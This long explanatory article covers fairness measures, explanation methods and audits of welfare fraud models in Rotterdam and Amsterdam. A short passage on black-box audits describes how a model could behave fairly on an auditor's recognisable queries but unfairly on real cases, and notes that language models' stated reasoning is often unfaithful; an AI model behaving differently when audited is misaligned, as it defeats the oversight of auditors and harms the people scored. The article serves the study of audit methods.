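# Detecting and Managing Demographic Bias in Machine Learning Models with Explanations

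## Demographic bias, explanations and how each is measured

Demographic bias in a machine learning model is a systematic difference in the model's decisions or errors tied to age, gender, race or socio-economic status. A machine learning model is a program that derives its rules from past records. For example, it can learn from the files of earlier borrowers to estimate whether a new applicant will repay. Welfare offices, banks, hospitals and employers use such models to rank and sort people. Differences between groups can arise even when the inputs do not include age, gender or race. Whether a difference is unfair depends on what causes it and what the decision is for.

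Fairness measures are numbers that compare a model's decisions or errors across groups. Explanation methods try to show what produced a decision, such as which inputs affected it or what change would have reversed it. Many researchers hope that explanations will help with fairness. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) sorted claims about such benefits in the literature into seven types in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*. They argued that anyone making such a claim should name the explanation method, the fairness aim and the people who benefit.

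### Direct use, proxies and disparities

The law restricts unequal treatment based on certain characteristics, such as race, sex or age, which are called protected attributes. A model uses a protected attribute directly when it takes the attribute as an input, and anyone with the list of inputs can see this.

Deleting a demographic attribute from a model's inputs leaves other inputs that carry information about it, called proxies. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give ZIP code as a proxy for race and occupation as one for gender. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, describe a parole model whose designers remove ethnic origin but keep the number of previous offenses. Past policing shaped that number, so it still carries some information about ethnic origin. Dropping every proxy is rarely practical, because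 few useful facts about a person are completely unrelated to race.

A disparity is a difference in results between groups, whatever the reason for it. US courts use a score called COMPAS to judge whether a defendant is likely to commit a violent crime. The score draws on more than 100 factors, excluding race. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) cites an analysis of defendants in Broward County, Florida, which found that among those who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more than twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled high-risk. This disparity alone is not enough to determine which inputs caused it or whether any of them acted as a proxy for race.

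Using a demographic attribute directly as an input can also benefit a disadvantaged group. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) compared a medical risk model with and without race as an input. Without race, the model underestimated Black participants' risk, partly because their family medical history, another input, is less completely reported. Including race raised Black participants' share of the people in the upper half of predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. Being in the upper half is an advantage when the model is used to decide who is offered screening.

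### Three measures on one table

In this invented example, a city uses a model to flag benefit recipients for fraud investigation. Groups A and B each have 100 people, some with steady incomes and some with irregular ones. Investigators later check everyone, flagged or not, so the city knows whose cases had nothing wrong with them.

| Group and income | People | Flagged | Nothing wrong | Nothing wrong, yet flagged |
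|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, steady | 80 | 8 | 70 | 6 |
| A, irregular | 20 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| **A, all** | **100** | **18** | **80** | **12** |
| B, steady | 40 | 4 | 34 | 2 |
| B, irregular | 60 | 30 | 26 | 4 |
| **B, all** | **100** | **34** | **60** | **6** |

Statistical parity means equal rates of a given decision across groups:

P(flag | group A) = P(flag | group B)

Here the rates are 18% and 34%. The model fails, and group B comes off worse.

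Conditional statistical parity asks for equal rates among people who are alike in some other respect that counts as a legitimate ground for the decision:

P(flag | group A, same income type) = P(flag | group B, same income type)

The model passes the test exactly because it flags both groups at the same rate within each income type. Among people with steady incomes, it flags 8 of 80 in group A and 4 of 40 in group B, or 10% of each. Among people with irregular incomes, it flags 10 of 20 in group A and 30 of 60 in group B, or 50% of each.

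The wrongful flag rate, also called the false positive rate, is the share of people with nothing wrong in their case whom the model flags. Equality requires:

P(flag | group A, nothing wrong) = P(flag | group B, nothing wrong)

That is 12 of 80 (15%) in group A and 6 of 60 (10%) in group B. The model fails again, but this time group A is worse off. The same 52 flags therefore disadvantage group B, neither group, or group A, depending on the measure.

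The pass on conditional parity depends on treating income type as a legitimate factor. Irregular incomes are three times as common in group B, which makes income type a proxy for group. Income type also helps predict which cases have something wrong with them. Of the 80 people with irregular incomes, 44 had something wrong in their case, compared with 16 of the 120 with steady incomes. No formula decides whether income type's usefulness as a predictor should outweigh its role as a proxy.

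The conflict would remain even if the model never erred. Something was wrong in 20% of group A's cases and 40% of group B's, so a perfect model would flag those shares and violate statistical parity. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) derives the same result for any two groups whose underlying rates differ. Corbett-Davies and colleagues showed that if a court making pretrial decisions wants to prevent as much violent crime as it can while detaining equal shares of each race, or while keeping wrongful detention rates equal, it must in general set a different risk threshold for each race. A single threshold applies the same standard to everyone but can leave large disparities between races.

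US employment regulators use a looser form of statistical parity called the 80% rule. As Kusner and Loftus describe it, each group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If not being flagged counts as acceptance in the invented city, the acceptance rates are 82% and 66%, a ratio of just over 80%. The model passes, although it flags group B nearly twice as often. When a decision adversely affects only a minority of people, comparing rates of favorable outcomes can make a large gap look small.

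The wrongful flag rate also has a weakness, because it depends on a record of who had done nothing wrong. The city in the example checked everyone, but real agencies mostly check people they already suspect. If they have looked harder at one group, the record will show more wrongdoing in that group. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends statistical parity where flawed or biased measurement makes the recorded outcome untrustworthy, but warns that this measure misleads where the true rates differ between groups. Both conditions may hold in the same data.

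### Bias in the target

Recorded outcomes also serve as the target, the quantity a model learns to predict. The best-known case of bias from this source is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra-care programs, which offer dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, similar tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital, along with the model's inputs and the patients' later health and costs. Outside researchers seldom get all of this data.

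The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Its inputs were age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race. The hospital treated the prediction as a measure of need. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the program, and doctors considered the rest above the 55th.

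At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicted cost accurately would rank Black patients too low on need. To explain the lower spending, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, competing demands from work and child care, and lower trust in the health system.

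The model would have passed a standard calibration check. A score is calibrated when people with the same score go on to have the same average outcome in every group, and the model's score was very nearly calibrated for cost. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) describe the model as "competently predicting the wrong thing" in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*.

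To estimate the effect on patients, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They compared White patients just above the cut-off with Black patients just below it and swapped them wherever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, repeating this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This rise came from ranking patients by illnesses they turned out to have, which a model can only predict. No new model was involved, although commentators, including Ragnedda and Ruiu, often credit the rise to a better target.

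For the effect of the target itself, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, all without race, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

| What the model predicted | Black share of the highest-risk group |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

The choice of target thus nearly doubled the Black share, though this effect is much smaller than the 46.5% figure would imply. Doctors' judgment made little difference by comparison. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, against 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores.

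A list of the most important inputs would not have exposed any of this. It would presumably have put earlier costs, diagnoses and medications near the top, all reasonable predictors of a patient's future needs, and race would have been absent. The list could have accurately described how the model reached its estimates and still missed the fault, which was in the target, the quantity the model was trained to predict, rather than in the inputs. At a given score, Black patients in the manufacturer's national dataset of about 3.7 million people had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer kept the inputs and the training process and changed only the target, to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

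Comparing the scores, group by group, with the outcome the institution cares about exposes the fault. In a later article for Brookings, *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it*, Obermeyer and his co-authors call that outcome the ideal target, and call the gap between it and the actual target "label choice bias." The comparison requires the scores, each person's group and data on the ideal target, but no access to the inside of the model. The data on the ideal target are the hardest to get. The hospital could compare its cost predictions with diagnoses and laboratory results, but a lender has no independent record of creditworthiness, and the police have no independent record of who commits crimes.

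### Kinds of explanation and the access each needs

What an explanation can reveal depends partly on how much of the system an auditor can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the term black-box access for cases where an auditor can only send inputs and observe outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights (the numbers set by training), activations (the numbers it computes while processing a particular input) and gradients (how much the output would change if a weight, activation or input changed slightly). Outside-the-box access covers training data, documentation and deployment details. An auditor can have either white-box or outside-the-box access without the other. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically leaves out the training data, so an auditor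 with the complete model may still be unable to inspect the data used to train it.

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for a model's output. The most widely used version, the Shapley value, averages an input's effect over all orders in which inputs could be added. Methods that alter inputs and observe the output need only black-box access and realistic cases to alter, while gradient-based methods need white-box access. Popoola and Sheppard point out that when a model leaves out the protected attribute, proxies for that attribute get the credit, so the attributions show ZIP code, for example, when the underlying factor is race.

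A counterfactual test changes one characteristic of a case, holds the rest fixed and compares the model's outputs. It needs only black-box access. An investigator might submit two patient profiles that are identical except for the name, which is typical of a different ethnic group in each. Kusner and Loftus caution that few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to change as a name, so such experiments can underestimate discrimination.

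A counterfactual explanation starts from one person's result and looks for a small change to that person's inputs that would have reversed it, such as a slightly higher income for a rejected borrower. In the usual formulation, a computer searches for an altered case x′ that minimizes

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f(x′) is the model's output for the altered case, y′ the output the person wanted, d(x, x′) the size of the change from the original case x, and λ a weight that sets how strictly the altered case must reach the wanted result. Black-box access suffices for the search. A single explanation of this kind says little about bias, but a comparison across groups can show that one group must change more than another to get the same answer.

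Some models are readable by design. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the weights are the explanation. An additive model replaces each weight with a curve that a person can plot and inspect. The reader needs white-box access to the weights or curves, though for a small model one published page may be enough. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, warn that when inputs are correlated, a weight no longer reliably shows its input's contribution. Proxies are usually correlated with other inputs, so making a model readable does not solve the problem of proxies.

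Heat maps are attributions for images. They color the regions that most influenced the output, such as the face or the background in a photograph of a nurse. Grad-CAM, a common method, computes the map from gradients, so it needs white-box access. Slower methods cover parts of the image one at a time and need only the model's outputs.

Researchers can look for a concept inside a network by reading its activations. The simplest way is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict an attribute such as a patient's sex from the activations alone. This requires white-box access, or at least partial access that includes the activations. If good probes fail, that is fairly strong evidence that the model does not represent the attribute at that point in the network. If a probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not be using it. To find out, the researcher has to alter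 the activations and see whether the output changes.

Stated reasoning is the reasoning that a language model writes out with its answer. It requires less access to the model than any other kind of explanation, since the reader needs only the text. An explanation is faithful if it reports the factors that drove the output, and language models' explanations of their own decisions are often unfaithful.

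Popoola and Sheppard argue that no black-box method, meaning one limited to a model's inputs and outputs, can certify that the model reasons the same way about all groups. In their proof sketch, a model behaves fairly on every query an auditor sends but unfairly on the cases it meets in use, so the auditor's explanations show no bias. This requires the auditor's queries to be distinguishable from real cases, which they can be when an attribution method generates unlikely combinations of inputs, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. Testing the model on the cases it actually decides prevents disparities in results from being hidden this way. However, two models can still give identical answers on all of those cases through different reasoning, and an auditor needs to examine their internal workings to tell them apart.

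## Rotterdam's welfare fraud score: changing one characteristic at a time

Between 2017 and 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine learning model to help choose which welfare recipients to investigate. Journalists later obtained the model, the code that built it and its training data, though without the outcome of each past investigation. They could then change one characteristic of a person and see how the score changed. Lighthouse Reports, the investigative newsroom that led the work, gives the fullest account of these tests in its *Methodology*.

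### The model and its use

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare benefits. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version of the city's welfare fraud model, and the city took over development in 2018. The model uses 315 inputs for each recipient to produce a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the chance that the person is breaking the welfare rules. The inputs include age, gender, neighborhood, children, the length of the person's last relationship and about 20 measures related to language. They do not include race, ethnicity or place of birth.

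Another 54 inputs come from caseworkers' judgments of matters such as appearance or the ability to influence others. Some of these judgments lose their meaning when they are converted to numbers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an article that Lighthouse Reports produced with the magazine *WIRED*, explains that a comment field becomes 1 if the caseworker wrote anything and 0 if the field is blank. A note that someone is eager to achieve results therefore has the same effect as a note that the person has no such desire.

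The model is a gradient boosting machine that combines 500 decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a person, in which each answer determines the next question and the last answer leads to a number. Rotterdam's trees have up to nine questions each. The training software builds the trees in sequence, fitting each new one to the errors left by the earlier ones. To score a person, the model adds up the numbers from all 500 trees and scales the total.

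Decision trees make the effect of any one input hard to state. If a tree splits on gender first, it may then use questions about language and money for men, and questions about children and relationships for women. Being male can then raise one person's score and lower another's, so an auditor can't look up a single weight for gender as they could in a linear model.

The city trained the model on 12,707 people it had already investigated, about half of whom had broken a rule. The label "fraud" covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating. Officials ranked all recipients by score and referred the top tenth for investigation, though they typically investigated only 1,000 to 1,500 people a year. According to the Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), the model selected up to a third of the people the city investigated each year. The city picked others at random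 or by theme, such as single men in a particular neighborhood.

Some investigations involved only bank statements and proof of address. Others included home visits, where officials reportedly counted toothbrushes to see who lived there. Small errors led to benefit cuts, demands for repayment or the loss of all benefits.

The city's internal evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection, a modest gain, but Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the evaluation for the journalists, called the model's performance "essentially random guessing." Random checks in Rotterdam found a violation in about 21% of cases. If the 50% refers to the rate of violations among the people selected, the model would have raised that rate to about 32%. This is better than chance, but about two-thirds of the people it selected would still have had nothing wrong in their case.

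### Getting the model, the code and the data

The journalists sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam would share its code. It also released the list of inputs, evaluations of the model's performance and a handbook for its data scientists. When Lighthouse Reports published *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, an early account of the project, the journalists could do only a partial audit because they lacked the training data. The city later handed over the trained model as well, when it faced possible court action.

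Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, but sent charts of how each input was distributed. The journalists found the actual rows of data in the code of the file that displayed the charts. The city confirmed that it had disclosed the rows by accident and asked the journalists to delete them. The rows contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes. After consulting privacy experts and media lawyers, the journalists kept the data for the analysis and decided to delete them after publication.

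This was white-box access plus much of the outside-the-box material, in Casper and colleagues' terms. But the rows did not include whether investigators had found fraud in each case, and the city declined to provide that information.

### Two tests

The journalists began by comparing real groups. They ran the model on the training data, found the score that separated the top 10% from the rest, and calculated the share of each group above that score. A proportional share would be 10%, so a group with 17% of its members above the score is over-represented by a factor of 1.7. This comparison tests statistical parity, and its results reflect all the differences between the groups, including their ages, language skills and family situations.

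To isolate a single characteristic, they made copies of the whole dataset. For gender, they set everyone to male in one copy and female in the other, kept all remaining inputs the same, and compared each person's two scores. This is a counterfactual test run on thousands of people at once. Lighthouse Reports treats it as a test of conditional statistical parity in which people must be alike in every other input. That condition is much stricter than the one in the earlier invented city, where people had to match only on income type.

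Write f for the model, and x for all of a person's inputs other than gender. The group comparison measures

average of f(woman, x) over the real women − average of f(man, x) over the real men

and the rescoring test measures

average of [f(woman, x) − f(man, x)] over everyone

Any gap in the rescoring test must come from the gender input, because x is identical on both sides. In the group comparison, x also differs between the women and the men.

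Real women scored 0.01 higher than real men on average. When only gender changed, the gap was almost 0.02, so women's other characteristics offset about half of the effect of the gender input. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the women in the data may have had better Dutch.

The difference between the two tests was starker on synthetic data. The journalists worried that a model might behave unusually on the records used to train it, so they generated a synthetic dataset with similar statistical patterns and repeated both tests. In this dataset, men were slightly more likely than women to be above the line, but the rescoring test still showed that being female clearly raised the score. An auditor who saw only the group comparison would have concluded that the model slightly favored women.

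Copying and rescoring is simple for an input with two values, but many of Rotterdam's inputs were harder. Some depend on one another. For example, a person marked as a parent must have at least one child. The journalists found more than 130 such rules in the code and data, and they changed linked inputs together. For inputs with hundreds of possible values, such as days at the current address, they tried a few exact numbers (0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000). They avoided ranges because a tree splits people at an exact cutoff, which could fall inside a range.

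### Results for single characteristics

| Characteristic | Comparing real groups | Changing only this characteristic |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Scores fall as age rises | Average score ranges from 0.45 to 0.559, highest for the young |
| Gender | Women's average score is 0.01 higher | Women's average score is almost 0.02 higher; women are 1.25 times as likely to be flagged |
| Parenthood | Parents are over-represented by a factor of almost 1.7 | With one child, over-represented by a factor of 1.09 |
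| Dutch language requirement | People who have not passed are almost twice as likely to be flagged | More than 1.5 times as likely |
| All measures of Dutch proficiency | | Poor Dutch makes a person 2.22 times as likely to be flagged |
| Money problems | Over-represented by a factor of 1.7, and more than twice as likely to be flagged as others | |

Age had by far the largest effect of any single input, about five times that of gender. The two tests also gave different results for parenthood, but in the opposite direction from gender. Parents were heavily over-represented among the people flagged, but changing just this input to make someone a parent raised their chance of being flagged only slightly. Most of the disparity came from other inputs that tend to accompany parenthood, such as having been in a relationship.

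The larger figure is as real as the smaller one, because a mother whom the model flags for her relationship history faces the same investigation as a mother flagged for having children. The rescoring test is most useful for finding direct discrimination, since it shows how the model uses an input. Comparing groups shows who bears the burden of investigation and can reveal a disparity that arises entirely through proxies.

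Language is the input closest to ethnic origin. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an independent body that advises the government, has concluded that selecting people as high-risk based on language is indirect discrimination by origin. Nationally, 51% of people on municipal benefits have a non-Western migration background, and 9% have a Western one. Rotterdam would not provide its own breakdown, so the journalists could not measure how closely poor Dutch correlated with ethnic origin among the people the model scored. People who spoke a language besides Dutch were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of 1.4, but Turkish speakers were under-represented. About half of the people in the data had the language code 0, and the city could not explain what it meant.

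The city already had a simpler explanation of its model, a ranking of the inputs by importance. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) reproduces part of the ranking from a letter by Richard Moti, the alderman responsible for work and income. On a scale where age scores 100, the number of days since a person received a language requirement scores 15.15 and being a woman scores 9.90. Having met the language requirement scores 4.18, in 44th place, and spoken Dutch scores 3.84, in 49th.

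Language looks minor in that list because the information about a person's Dutch is spread over some 20 inputs, each of which gets only part of the credit. Their combined effect became visible when the journalists changed them together. The ranking also omits the direction of each effect, so it gives age the top score without showing whether youth or old age raises the risk. Van Schie and colleagues argue that officials could have spotted the bias before the model went into use by examining the input categories against the history of Dutch welfare policy, which has long treated single and migrant mothers with suspicion. This check takes little effort and doesn't require a model. It would have identified the right inputs to worry about, but not how much each one mattered or in which direction.

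### Profiles that combine characteristics

Because the trees let inputs interact, the combined effect of several characteristics may differ from the sum of their separate effects. Testing every combination of 315 inputs is impossible, so the journalists built a few profiles from interviews with more than a dozen people who had been investigated and from the characteristics that had raised scores in the single-input tests. For each profile, they made a copy of the dataset for every combination of the chosen characteristics, then watched how the scores changed as they switched one characteristic after another.

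One profile was a mother with money problems who had been in a relationship for two years. She was almost three times as likely as a man with the opposite characteristics to be flagged. When the journalists also set her age to 28, more than 28% of the dataset scored above the high-risk line. Another profile was an Arabic-speaking man with poor Dutch who shared a home with three others in Delfshaven, a district where nearly 70% of residents have a migrant background. When the journalists applied this profile and added a caseworker's view that he would take a long time to find a job, more than 16% of the dataset scored above the line.

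The journalists then merged the two profiles into a migrant mother and compared her with a single Dutch man. She was more than five times as likely to be flagged. When they gave everyone in the dataset her characteristics, more than 26% scored high enough to be flagged, which implies that about 5% would be flagged with the Dutch man's.

The factor of five compares two extreme profiles that the journalists invented, using characteristics they already knew would raise the score. It therefore measures how far the model could separate people on these characteristics, not how much more often the city flagged real migrant mothers than real single Dutch men.

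The *WIRED* article turned similar profiles into positions on a list of 30,000 people, where anyone above 27,000 was at risk of investigation. It started with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam and changed him step by step into a hypothetical single mother named Sara:

| Change | Places moved | New position |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 16,815 |
| Female | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
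| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggling to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

Sara differs from the man in eight of the 315 inputs, and only the last change takes her past 27,000. The journalists did not have the city's actual list, so they simulated one from the average and spread of its scores, assuming a bell-shaped distribution. Scores in such a distribution cluster in the middle, so a given rise in score moves someone past more people there than near the top. Each effect also depends on the characteristics already in place, so the order of the changes matters. For these reasons, the results do not show that gender mattered more than twice as much as unpaid bills. Shapley values remove the dependence on order but require many more runs of the model.

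The same change can also affect one person's score much more than the average. Pepita Ceelie, a 61-year-old recipient whom the model selected in 2021, entered her own details into the journalists' reconstruction of the system. It started with average values and a score of 0.3483. Having no plan to find work raised the score to 0.4174. Twenty years in the same home lowered it to 0.3891, and living outside central Rotterdam raised it above 0.4 again. When she switched the gender from male to female, the score rose to 0.5123, an increase apparently several times the average effect of gender. Her adult son and her divorce raised it further, to a final 0.643, a high-risk score. The city had investigated her twice and found no wrongdoing both times.

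### What the training data explain

The training data may help explain the test results. People under 27 make up 6.93% of Rotterdam's welfare recipients, so a representative training set of 12,707 would contain about 880 of them. The actual set contained 52, or 0.4%. Yet young people received the highest scores, and age was the most important input.

A rate estimated from so few cases is imprecise. If half of a random sample of 52 people had broken a rule, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, compared with about 3 points for a sample of 880. The 52 were probably not a random sample, since the city often chose people by theme or after anonymous tips.

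The *WIRED* reporters concluded that the model had learned to score young people from a sample too small to be useful. This is a fair criticism of the scores for people under 27. It does not explain the whole age effect, because scores kept falling with age among older people, who supplied more than 12,600 of the training cases. A larger sample of the same kind would not have shown whether that decline reflected real behavior or past investigators' choices.

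Past investigators' choices about whom to check could have distorted any of the results. Suppose that 21% of men and 21% of women on benefits have violations. A city checks 1,000 men at random and finds 210 violations. It checks 1,000 women after tips from neighbors, which tend to identify people who are more likely to have violations, and finds 500. A model trained on these records would score women as more than twice as likely as men to have a violation. Lighthouse Reports gives a similar scenario, without numbers, to show how selection alone can create a false association. Rotterdam would not disclose how it had selected the people in the training data, so the journalists could not tell which groups the selection had affected.

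### Limits of the tests

The journalists did not have the outcomes of past investigations, so they could not calculate the wrongful flag rate for any group. They could show that the model gave people with poor Dutch higher scores, but not whether it wrongly flagged them more often. Outcome labels would have only partly helped, because the most informative comparison would use people the city had checked at random, and the journalists did not know which rows represented those people.

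The sample also differed from the population. About half the people in it had broken a rule, compared with 21% of those checked at random, and their risk scores were higher than those in the city overall. Setting the high-risk threshold at the top tenth of the sample was therefore stricter than the city's own threshold. With an estimate of the city's threshold, nearly 50% of the people in the dataset would be high-risk if they were changed to migrant mothers, instead of 26%. The journalists tried several other thresholds and found similar differences between groups, so the direction of the results is more reliable than the exact ratios.

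Another weakness of the method is that setting everyone in a dataset to one value creates some combinations that are rare in reality, such as a person over 60 with a young child. The model will score any combination, but its score for an unusual one is an extrapolation that no real case supports. The rules for linked inputs removed impossible combinations but not improbable ones. The synthetic dataset has the same problem because the journalists changed its rows in the same way. The problem should be small for gender, where most of the altered people remain plausible, and larger for profiles that change many inputs at once.

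In *The Mathematical Validation of AI*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Versluis (2025) used the published synthetic data and 13 of the journalists' profiles to test ways of reducing the bias. Small changes in the inputs, or in the weight given to unusual cases, substantially altered which profiles were over-represented among the highest scores. Some methods narrowed the gaps, but without real fraud labels Versluis could not tell whether they also made the model worse at predicting fraud.

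### The city's reply and an unused check

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said that its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It acknowledged that the model could never be entirely free of bias. It also acknowledged that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, but noted that some people born in the Netherlands also struggle to read and write. It had changed the selection of inputs four times before it stopped using the model.

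The changes show how hard it is to remove proxies one by one. According to the list that van Schie and colleagues reproduce, the city removed gender and several language inputs in 2021 but kept the number of children and the age at first childbirth. That age is calculated as a mother's age minus her oldest child's, so it would still carry information about gender.

The city disputed the word "fraud." Its letter to the city council, *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023), describes the investigations as periodic interviews to check whether a benefit still fitted the person's situation. The city said fraud investigations were a separate procedure that used no algorithm and began only with a concrete tip or signal. It also said staff conducted every interview in the same way, however the person had been selected. An independent committee that reviewed the case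 accepted the formal distinction. However, it thought an invitation can still feel like an accusation to the recipient, according to *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023).

The same committee judged which inputs a city could reasonably use. It rejected gender, low literacy and the number of children, but accepted age, even though age had the greatest effect on Rotterdam's scores. It also rejected the boosted trees, saying that a city must be able to explain why it selected someone and that the method was too complex for this.

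Rotterdam had the means to find some of the disparities itself. Its code contained a script that checked whether people of a given gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented in the top tenth of scores. The internal handbook did not mention the script, and the city confirmed it had never run it. Annemarie de Rotte, the city's director of income, said that officials had run similar tests and found some groups over-represented and others under-represented. In 2021, the year the city suspended the model, Moti nevertheless insisted that there was no bias in its inputs or outputs.

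The script needed only scores and group membership, not fraud labels or an explanation of the model. It would have been well suited to finding the disparities by age and gender, but it had no test for language or parenthood, so on its own it would have missed the 2.22-fold effect of poor Dutch. The Rotterdam Court of Audit (Rekenkamer Rotterdam) had noticed the language problem by other means. In its 2021 report, *gekleurde technologie*, it warned that low literacy could act as a proxy and lead to biased results, and that the city had taken too few precautions. It also found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms performed better than older methods.

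Rotterdam went back to selecting people at random while it worked on a successor. According to *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage Ontwikkeling algoritme heronderzoeken (Pilotfase)* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023), the city planned to train the new model only on people selected at random, so that earlier investigators' choices would not carry over. It also wanted a readable model so that staff could explain an individual's score. The city had paused the project by September 2023. Amsterdam took its own readable model as far as a live trial.

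## Amsterdam's readable welfare model and its live trial

Amsterdam began designing a welfare fraud model called Smart Check in 2019. The city left gender, nationality and age out of the inputs, and chose a type of model that lets a person see how much each input adds to a score. It tested the model for bias on past applications and corrected the bias it set out to remove. The correction worked in testing but not when the city tried the model on new applicants.

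The journalists who had studied Rotterdam's model also examined Amsterdam's. Privacy law barred the city from sharing records of individual applicants, so the journalists wrote tests, and city officials ran them on the real data and sent back totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes the arrangement as apparently the first of its kind. The totals covered investigation outcomes, which the journalists had lacked in Rotterdam, so they could calculate how often the model wrongly flagged people in each group. However, they had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

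### A sum of curves

Smart Check is an explainable boosting machine, a kind of additive model. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, give its formula, which for a yes-or-no prediction amounts to:

s = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here β₀ is a baseline shared by everyone, and xⱼ is the person's value on input j. Each fⱼ is a curve that turns this value into a positive or negative contribution. The terms fᵢⱼ cover a limited number of pairs of inputs whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The second line converts the total s into a score between 0 and 1.

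The training software builds the curves from boosted decision trees, as in Rotterdam's model, but each tree can use only one input. The software cycles repeatedly through the inputs, making a tiny correction to one curve at a time. Each finished curve works as a lookup table. On five datasets, Nori and colleagues found that these models ranked cases about as well as ordinary boosted trees, so a readable model need not be much less accurate.

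Consider an invented applicant and a model with four inputs:

| Part of the model | Applicant's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | −0.40 |
| Earlier benefits | One earlier claim | +0.35 |
| Assets | €2,000 | −0.20 |
| Addresses on file | Three | +0.45 |
| Monthly income | €400 | +0.15 |
| Earlier benefits and addresses together | | +0.10 |
| **Total (s)** | | **0.45** |

A total of 0.45 gives a score of 0.61. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56, so this person would face an investigation. The table also shows how having three addresses raised the score. If a single address contributed −0.10 and the paired term were then zero, the applicant's total would be −0.20 and the score 0.45, well below the threshold. This explanation is exact because the model only looks up these numbers and adds them.

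### What Smart Check was for

Rotterdam's model ranked people who already received benefits, while Smart Check screened new applications. A caseworker normally screens these applications and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to a city policy adviser's figures in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), an *MIT Technology Review* article. With Smart Check, the city hoped to investigate fewer applications and find errors in a larger share of them.

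The model used 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers avoided likely proxies such as postal codes. The city initially considered including age but dropped it after objections from the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their representatives.

A flag did not lead to automatic rejection. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's public entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether the application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

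The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Investigators had labeled more than half of these cases "investigation-worthy," whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the city's beneficiaries. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation. The model therefore learned from officials' judgments about an unusually suspicious set of cases.

### The city's measure of fairness

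Amsterdam wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups. News accounts often describe this aim as equal rates of wrongful flags, but the city's measure was slightly different from the wrongful flag rate. It divided the number of people wrongly flagged by everyone in the group, including those whose applications did deserve investigation. Lighthouse Reports calls this the false positive share, and published figures for the original model that show how much the choice matters:

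| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with nothing wrong (wrongful flag rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch applicants on the city's measure, and 70% more likely on the wrongful flag rate. The last row shows the opposite disparity, with flags on Dutch applicants more often mistaken.

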